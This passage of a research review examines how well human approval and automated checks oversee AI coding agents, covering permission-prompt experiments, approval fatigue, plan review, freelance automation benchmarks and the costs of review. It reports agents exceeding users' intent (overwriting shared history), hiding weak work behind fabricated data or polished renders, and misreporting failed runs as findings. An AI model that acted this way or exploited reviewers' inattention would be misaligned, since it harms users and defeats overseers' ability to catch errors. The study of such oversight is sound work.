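Suppose a job would take a person five hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and checking the agent's work takes an hour. If failures do no damage, delegating the job takes the person 3.5 hours on average, a saving of 1.5 hours. If each failure also takes four hours to repair, the average rises to 5.5 hours, which is longer than doing the job without the agent. The agent's benchmark result is the same in both cases. A user who delegates only short jobs may be sensibly staying in the range where the agent seldom fails.

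Some overhang probably existed in early 2026, since people take time to learn what a new tool can do. The logs don't show how large it was or whether it extended to work where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's logs to analyse how individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff use Codex. In one week of June 2026, about 67% of users in organisations never had two agents working at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI staff. Among staff, 29% had five or more running at once at some point. The median employee ran 2.5 hours of agent work a day, while those at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

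Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. Their argument probably supports an overhang better than the METR comparison does, although OpenAI's staff also have unlimited usage, colleagues to learn from and work that suits the tool unusually well.

Outside customers were delegating bigger jobs too. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of 2026, to about 26%, by a model's estimate. Users tended to make large requests at the start of a conversation and ask for smaller refinements afterwards. Both running time and task size measure how much work people hand over, and either could grow even if a person still approved every command.

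Most code changes at Google DeepMind still involved a person, even though people there know the models well and have good reason to delegate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. By September, AI was making 91.3% of the lab's code changes, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But only 11.9% of proposed changes counted as fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% still needed a human to steer or contribute.

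That 88% covers a wide range of human involvement. A change that took three one-line clarifications counts the same as one where an engineer rewrote its core. The 88% may also include changes that people wrote themselves. If the autonomous share (11.9%) and the AI-made share (91.3%) refer to the same set of changes, about 13% of the AI-made changes were autonomous.

"Autonomous" here describes how the agent produced the change, and someone may still have approved it. Across Google, developers review the AI-generated code, which makes up 75% of new code according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. So the DeepMind figure is evidence that agents still get a lot of direction from people, but it doesn't measure how often changes take effect without human approval.

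### Whether the work was any good

Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, since these would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its logs show that many users dislike working that way. The logs don't show what users lose when they stop approving every action, because the study didn't measure whether the work succeeded for users outside the company.

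The *SWE-chat* logs also connect each session to the code that the developer finally saved. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote made it into the saved version. That share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, compared with 56% in sessions where the developer wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agent did better work in the first group or the developers looked at its work less closely.

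The security results suggest that code written by agents gets less scrutiny. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in changes that agents wrote almost entirely, 0.15 where the work was shared and 0.12 where people wrote everything. These are scanner warnings, and nobody established that an attacker could exploit them. The categories also record who wrote the code, not who approved it. A developer can approve every command in a session where the agent writes every line, and developers in the sessions where agents wrote almost all the code pushed back about as often as the others did.

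## How well human approval catches harmful actions

Usage logs show that many people stop reading an agent's permission prompts or switch them off. How much this reduces safety depends on how many harmful actions they would have refused if they had kept reading the prompts. Researchers can measure this by planting a harmful action among ordinary ones and recording whether the reviewer refuses it.

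### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

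The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated action check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also published how often each side caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
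| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check can stop a command, together they stop 943. Adding the person to the check raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the check were apparently also harder for people to recognise as harmful, which makes a person less useful as a second safeguard.

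All this assumes that the person can only add refusals. If the person could also overrule the check, the pair would stop only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13%. Real users would probably take more care over a command that the software had already flagged, so 13% is a pessimistic estimate. Still, adding a human sign-off could make an automated check much weaker if the sign-off can cancel a block.

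The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but Anthropic did not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If the placement wasn't random, some of the decline could arise because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the late-session results.

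### Whether the result applies to real work

Anthropic published both the experiment and its figures on permission settings to support making auto mode the default. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company's interest in the result is a reason to replicate the experiment, but the more serious doubts are about how closely the test resembled ordinary work.

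The testers were not working on their own code, and a wrong click had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and may know, for instance, that a server labelled "test" holds real customer records. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often subtler. It is hard to tell whether, overall, developers doing real work would catch more or fewer harmful actions than the testers did.

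Even if real developers caught such commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41% of them, still less than half of what the check caught.

A catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful actions. The experiment's published results don't include false alarms for either side. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article from Anthropic, reports that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff.

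The same article reports less favorable results for the check on real mistakes. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 cases in which an agent had tried to do more than an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. Some cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects evidently do stop some actions like these, perhaps including a few that the check would have allowed.

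The engineers examined the misses and found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The check has to infer how much the user meant to permit from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, whereas the user already knows. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person involved, but the experiment could hardly test it because its testers had no project of their own to protect.

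*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped.

### Flagged sessions from real users

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. Its researchers took sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant an easily reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

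Serious harm (severity 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either arrangement causes harm overall. They can show which is safer only if the safety systems flag both kinds of session equally readily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and that 24 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Uneven flagging is quite possible, because the systems might flag a session for an alarming command that the check then blocked.

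There are other possible explanations for the gap:

- Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.
- The allow-rules that many users have written apply in full in manual mode, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest ones. Some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may therefore come from commands that nobody saw.
- A model graded the harm. If it has the same blind spots as the model behind the check, it will overlook some of the harm that the check let through.

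The comparison is mildly reassuring about auto mode, because a large increase in serious harm would probably have shown up even in flagged sessions. It is much weaker than the experiment as evidence that manual approval causes or permits more harm.

### Why people approve without looking

Approval fatigue can't explain most of the testers' failures, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Cutting the number of prompts might bring a tired reviewer's catch rate back up to about 17%, which is still poor.

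Research on older kinds of automation suggests what else may be going on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review several findings from that work and argue that they apply to agents:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect the very first prompt.
- Complacency is a decline in monitoring when a system seems to work well. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as a developer waiting for an agent often is.
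- The "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983, is that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it finally needs help.

Studies of computer security have found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, and that Android users often overlooked or misunderstood what an app was asking to access. An agent's prompts can be even harder to judge. A request to run a script may show only the script's name, so even a careful reader can't see what the script would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing cause in 105 of 290 reports of file damage, partly because of uninformative prompts.

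Developers' own accounts suggest that many know they aren't reading closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About 77% claimed to check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. If people did this reliably, Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, but the contrast is a reason to be sceptical of reviewers' accounts of their own care.

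Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An organisation with strict code review therefore can't assume that its developers also look closely at commands, some of which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code.

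Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more casually, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that a warning in a training course is unlikely to fix the problem by itself, though it doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

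If attention is limited, sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. The share of harmful actions stopped is:

share stopped = share sent to the reviewer × reviewer's catch rate

Suppose a system sends every action to a human reviewer who, after a long run of prompts, catches 5% of the harmful ones. A more selective system that sends only half of the harmful actions for review, but keeps the reviewer's catch rate at 17%, would stop 8.5% of all harmful actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) develops this argument with a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer, but doesn't test it on people. The example also shows that selectivity achieves little if the reviewer is poor to begin with.

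### People without a software background

In a smaller, independently funded experiment, people caught far more. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

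The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. Much of the overreach they allowed was harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action, they refused about 68% of the overreaching actions.

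Several features of the study probably made the task easier than approving shell commands. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreaching, so participants were often reminded that the assistant needed watching. They took about eight seconds per prompt. However, no real money or data was at stake, and people might be more careful with their own. The two figures, about 60% and 13.6%, are too far apart to treat either as the catch rate of human approval in general.

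In Yan's second group, people could overrule a model's check. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreaching. The 44 participants still approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. Software that blocked all ten actions would have stopped every overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. Although this group had 10 prompts instead of 18, it refused slightly less of the overreach than the group asked to approve every action.

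A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. After statistical adjustment, these rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

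It is unclear why they approved so much more than the other groups. A "never" rule works even when nobody is paying attention. Every attempt to read private data in the study was overreach, so this rule would have stopped all of them, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an approval system works.

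### Approving plans

People seem to engage with plans much more than with individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans are less frequent, are written in ordinary language, and arrive before the user has turned to other work.

People also refuse harmless requests, so neither percentage measures how often they catch harmful ones. A user may refuse 39 of 100 plans because they prefer a different design and still accept the one that leads to deleted customer data. The figures are decent evidence that people read plans, but not that they spot dangerous ones.

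*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 participants used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as making a credit card payment or choosing a travel itinerary. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could correct its steps as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

Editing helped with one badly flawed plan, in which the agent had combined two actions into a single step and so missed a transaction. None of the people who couldn't edit the plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could. But people also spoiled good plans. On one task where the original plan was perfect, around 90% of results were correct when people couldn't edit it, and below 80% when they could. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results.

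Participants were also poor judges of when to step in. Many trusted flawed plans, and taking part in the planning did not make their trust more accurate. He et al. suggest that a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models presumably write fewer flawed plans. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to fix but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

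In the itinerary task, the agent's plan was correct, but while carrying it out the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving the plan couldn't catch this mistake because it hadn't happened yet, and a better plan wouldn't have prevented it. People who could correct individual steps got the right result about 22% of the time, compared with roughly 5% for those who couldn't.

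### Checking at intervals and at the end

A compromise is to have the agent stop for checks at a few points during the task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair their mistakes, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. A model placed the intermediate checks where they would save the most time, based on how long checking takes and how much work would have to be redone if a mistake were found late.

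The intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a final review, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. An early error can spoil everything that follows, so finding it sooner saves work. But the experiment measured time and did not include harmful actions that a check might have prevented. It also doesn't show that intermediate checks are better than approving every step.

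People who review only finished work can miss basic errors. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies at Microsoft Research with 12 people in each. In the first, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order that an agent was placing. The cart held only two items, but the participant believed the agent's log, which showed three.

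In the last study, 12 participants judged whether an agent's answers were correct, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer and a full record of the agent's steps. Overall accuracy was 73% with a standard display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The improvement came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident in it, and their average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A list of ticked requirements may therefore increase reviewers' confidence more than it improves their decisions.

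These reviewers knew that their task was to find errors, which may be why they did much better than Anthropic's testers. Even under these good conditions, the reviewers missed almost half of the wrong answers. A developer who approves an agent's work between meetings is unlikely to spend five minutes on each answer.

### Which forms of approval have support

The evidence for using human approval of every action as a coding agent's main protection is weak. The better results in Yan's experiment came from a short series of plainly worded prompts, but the prompts in a long coding session are neither few nor plainly worded. The evidence is much stronger for an automated check that can block clearly dangerous commands without human approval, although its record on ambiguous requests is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

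Reserving human approval for a few high-stakes actions is the most promising alternative. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This would limit fatigue and use what people know about their own systems. But the testers' poor results early in a session suggest that making prompts rare isn't enough. The prompt also has to explain what the action would do and why it needs a decision. None of these experiments tested developers on rare, well-explained prompts about their own projects, so the case for this arrangement is still mostly inference.

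Some evidence suggests that approving an agent's plan helps correct its direction and that intermediate checks save time, but there is no good evidence that either stops harmful actions. Output approval can catch a useful share of errors when reviewers have time and expect to find some. It suits work that has no effect until someone accepts it, such as a code change, provided that tests or other checks are in place to catch errors that reviewers miss.

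## The same work done by agents alone and with people

The experiments on permission prompts measured how well people stop harmful actions. Organisations also need to know whether an agent can finish a job by itself and, if it can't, how much a person's help adds and what it costs. Some researchers give agents whole jobs with no help and compare the results with a professional's work. Others have people work alongside an agent and vary what the people can do.

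### Freelance projects with nobody helping

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that human professionals have already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects range from architecture and product design to video editing and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, any files the job needs and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

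The agent gets the brief and the files and works without human help. Three evaluators then compare its result with the professional's work and decide, as a reasonable client would, whether it fulfils the brief as well as the professional's and is acceptable as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority accept the agent's result.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Nearly 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and about 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

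The rate has risen rapidly since then. The July 2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
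| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise up to July, because the testers also improved the harness. By then each agent had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent, the critic, checked the finished files against the brief and sent the first agent back to revise until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but didn't publish figures for runs with and without it. A company that runs the same model with fewer tools and no critic would probably get a lower success rate.

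The evaluators in the original study agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is less reassuring because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every submission marked a success, which protects against lenient grading better than a high agreement rate does. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

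The 41.3% is also a share of only the jobs in the index, not of all remote work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and some that are hard to evaluate, such as back-end programming. The freelancer who did each job also supplied the brief, which helps ensure that it contains everything the agent needs, whereas real clients often leave things out.

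In the July results, agents did not succeed less often on jobs that take people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. This is a further problem with using METR's time estimates to decide how much independence to give an agent. Those estimates may work for software, but on this mix of jobs the length of a task is a poor guide to whether it needs a person.

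### Why none of the models met Epoch's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. This seems to conflict with the freelance result, since the six included Fable 5.2, which matched or beat a professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects.

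Epoch had run a similar trial in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief*. The researchers gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

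The researchers graded the work by hand against a list of requirements for each task. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two tests. An agent with a 41.3% chance of passing each of 11 unrelated tasks would fail all of them only about three times in a thousand. The tests differ in several other ways that together can account for the gap.

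The biggest difference is probably the standard. The index measures whether a client would accept the work in place of a freelancer's, and half of its projects cost $200 or less. Epoch judges whether the work is good enough to come from its own staff, so the same work can pass one standard and fail the other. In the November trial, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

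Epoch also needs the agent to meet every requirement at once, and a high average leaves a lot of room to fall short. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time:

0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02

Real requirements aren't independent, and some of Epoch's tasks may have fewer than 20. But the calculation shows why an agent can get most things right and still never submit work the organisation could use as it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) says that a 65% score "is still a failed task", since a manager would reject or revise every one of those submissions.

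The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense in a test of what remains difficult, but it means that the finding "no model passed any task" excludes a task that a model could do.

Finally, Epoch's tasks rely more on judgment about what matters. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on the tested models' output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An experienced colleague would probably have noticed the mistake in a minute or two. In November, the models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check their own work would not reliably have helped.

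Both results can therefore be true. An agent working alone can now complete a large minority of self-contained commissions to a client's satisfaction, but it still can't meet a demanding employer's standard on work that depends on judgment. Most organisations have both kinds of work, so the 41.3% is a poor guide to how much of a particular team's work an agent could take over.

### Three kinds of human help

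If an agent working alone fails on more than half of its projects, adding a person seems an obvious improvement. But "adding a person" can mean at least three things:

- Supplying missing information. A traveller tells the agent that she won't take a night flight.
- Correcting errors. She notices that the hotel dates are a day off, and either fixes them or tells the agent to.
- Vetoing actions. She refuses a booking before the agent pays for it.

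People can give an agent information, correct its work or veto its actions, but only the veto is approval. If the agent stops after each refusal, approval can prevent harm but can't raise the completion rate. If the agent tries again, the refusal has served partly as a correction, because the agent has learned from it that something was wrong. So when people and agents together complete more work than agents alone, the gain probably comes mostly from information and correction, and it is weak evidence for requiring approval.

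*Collaborative Gym* (2024) shows how easily the three get mixed. People worked with an agent to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the literature review for a research paper. Many had a real need for the result, and the study paid them $8 an hour. A traveller knows her own budget and tastes, which an agent working alone would have to guess. Any advantage for the pair could come from that knowledge, even if the traveller never caught a mistake or refused an action.

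In one part of the study, each participant first did a session in which they had to take turns with the agent, then a matched session without that rule. After each session, they rated the outcome and how satisfied they were.

Everyone did the session with turn-taking first, so practice alone could have made the second session go better. People may also be generous when rating a plan they helped to make. Half the participants could have started without turn-taking, and outside judges could have graded the plans without knowing which session they came from. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer trials can easily repeat these design problems.

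Microsoft Research built *Magentic-UI* (2025), an open-source agent that browses the web, partly so that researchers could study such choices. It has separate features for involving the user. With co-planning, the user works on the plan with the agent before it starts. With co-tasking, they share the work while it is under way. Action guards hold certain actions until the user approves them. Researchers could in principle switch these features on one at a time and give every version the same tasks.

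The Microsoft team tested the agent on its own, with simulated users, and in qualitative studies with real people. Simulated users are a cheap way to find out whether a missing fact would have let the agent complete a task. But they don't get bored or take breaks, and their time costs almost nothing. Trials with them therefore can't show whether human help is worth its cost, and would probably overstate how well approval works over a long session.

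The experiment by He and colleagues separates the kinds of help somewhat better. On its itinerary task, people who could correct the agent's steps got the right result more often than those who couldn't. If participants could only accept or refuse the wrong itinerary, refusing it would have prevented a bad booking but left them without a trip. Correction also explains the time that Zhou and colleagues saved with intermediate checks.

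The failures in the other trials suggest which kind of help would be most useful. The freelance briefs were meant to be complete, so missing information probably caused few of the failures in that trial. Someone would instead have to notice faults such as corrupted files and videos that were too short, and get them fixed. Epoch's agents had the background information a new employee would get but nobody to ask, and a short conversation might have helped them match the house style for graphics. This is a guess, because neither trial tested it.

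A cleaner trial would randomly assign the same tasks to four groups. The agent would work alone in the first group and could ask a person questions in the second. In the third, the person could comment on drafts, and in the fourth, the person could only accept or refuse the work. The researchers would also record how many minutes each person spent, since an agent that asks many questions may produce excellent work without saving any time.

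### Mistakes that look like finished work

A person can correct an agent's work only if they can see that something is wrong with it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people and agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents did worse work, and they often hid its shortcomings by making up data or misusing advanced tools.

The agents also tended to write code for everything, including visual design, where people mostly work through a program's menus and buttons. This makes supervision harder, because a designer who would spot a problem immediately when watching a colleague move a logo may not be able to tell much from a script that generates the whole page.

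Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the general finding of worse quality may no longer hold for many tasks. The faking seems to have lasted longer. One project in the July 2026 round of the Remote Labor Index required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work.

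The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, and the attempt went badly. The judge was an agent that opened both versions of the work and decided whether a client would accept the new one. The researchers tuned its threshold so that it matched the human acceptance rate on older models, then used it on two models it had not seen:

| Model | People accepted | AI judge accepted |
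|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted all of Opus 4.8's good work, people had rejected more than half of what it accepted (at least 10.5 of 18.8 percentage points). For GPT-5.5, the share was at least 65%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress.

This is almost the reverse of the result for dangerous commands, where software caught far more than people did. A command that deletes a database can be recognised from its text and the user's request, but judging a building plan requires opening it in the right program and knowing what a client would want. The Center for AI Safety points out that an automated judge which can't operate the software well has the same weaknesses as the agent it is grading. A judge built on a newer model may do better, but an organisation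 that automates the approval of actions shouldn't assume it can also automate the approval of outputs.

### What a reviewed attempt costs

The Remote Labor Index has enough figures to work out whether it pays to let an agent try first. Suppose a client gives a project to an agent, has someone review the result and hires a freelancer if the reviewer rejects it. If the agent costs A, the review costs R, the agent succeeds with probability p and the freelancer charges H, the expected cost is:

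A + R + (1 − p)H

The average freelancer's price is $632.60 for 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, which costs about $4 at that rate. The table below uses the full July budget as the agent's cost. This estimate is on the high side, because the testers chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust. It also assumes that Fable 5.2 would cost as much as Fable 5.

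| Arrangement | Success rate | Agent | Review | Freelancer after rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer only | n/a | $0 | $0 | $633 | $633 |
| Opus 4.8, then review | 8.3% | $50 | $4 | $580 | $634 |
| Fable 5, then review | 15.8% | $150 | $4 | $533 | $687 |
| Fable 5.2, then review | 41.3% | $150 | $4 | $371 | $525 |

On these assumptions, trying Fable 5 first would have cost more than going straight to the freelancer, even though Fable 5 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Trying Fable 5.2 first would save about $108 a project, or 17%. If the agent costs $150 a project, it has to succeed more than roughly 24% of the time for the client to save money. For a $200 project, it would have to succeed more than 77% of the time at that cost, but the agent probably costs less on smaller jobs.

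In the table, the reviewer can only accept or reject an attempt, not correct it, so a rejected attempt is worthless. If the freelancer could reuse enough of each rejected attempt to save about 10% of the work, Fable 5 would break even too. That saving may be realistic for a nearly finished report, but much less so for a building model that someone has to redraw.

Skipping the review would save only about $4 per project, and the client would receive every failure. Replacing the person with the AI judge would save slightly less, because the judge costs money to run, and at least ten unacceptable pieces of work by Opus 4.8 would get through per hundred projects. On these figures, having a person approve the output costs very little compared with doing the work.

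The reviewers in the study could compare the agent's work with a finished professional version, which a client wouldn't have. Without one, a reviewer will take longer or make more mistakes. If a client wrongly accepted one in ten of Fable 5's failures, they would accept about 16 good projects and 8 bad ones out of 100, so a third of the accepted work would be unacceptable. One in ten may be optimistic, because the reviewers studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed about half of the wrong answers.

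The calculation also assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. In October 2025, the 2.5% of projects on which Manus succeeded made up only 1.2% of the total value, so it was succeeding more often on cheaper projects. If agents still do, the savings would be smaller than the table shows. The July finding that longer jobs were no harder for agents is some evidence that this pattern has weakened.

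The total also leaves out delay. A client who tries the agent first may wait up to a day and then still need a freelancer for a week. For a job with a deadline, the delay could matter more than $108.

### Work without consequences

When an agent failed in these trials, the result was a bad file and a low grade. The freelance agents worked on a separate virtual computer, where they couldn't overwrite a client's only copy of a design or send an invoice to the wrong customer. Epoch's agents had their own workspace, and the researchers decided what to do with the output. In practice, both tests used output approval on work that had no effect until someone accepted it.

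There is little for a person to veto in such a setting, so the trials can't show how valuable a veto would be when an agent can make payments or change live systems. The 41.3% figure also can't show that an agent is safe enough to work alone in those cases. A useful trial would have to include irreversible actions and count the harm separately from the completed tasks.

The trials were also short. Each freelance project lasted at most 24 hours in the July round, and Epoch allowed a single attempt. Over several months, an employee could teach the agent the house style, and the organisation could learn which tasks not to give it. Both would probably favour giving the agent more independence. But the reviewer might stop reading closely, the software around the agent would change, and small errors could build up in records that nobody had opened since the agent edited them.

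## What happens to agents' code changes in public repositories

The trials of whole tasks ended when someone graded the agent's work. Public code repositories, which hold projects' code and its history, show what happens afterwards, when people have to use and maintain such work. Agents usually submit their changes there as pull requests.

Pull requests are unusually good evidence because researchers can use them to calculate acceptance rates. GitHub, which hosts most public projects, keeps the requests that maintainers rejected as well as those they accepted. It also records which account opened each request, which account merged it and when. The project's later history is public too, so anyone can check months afterwards whether developers undid or repaired the change.

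### How many changes projects accept

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan first released in 2025. Researchers mostly work with a subset of 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories that have more than 100 stars (bookmarks from users, a rough sign of popularity). Five coding agents wrote these requests between December 2024 and July 2025. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones behind those agents, so the rates below shouldn't be taken as a measure of today's agents.

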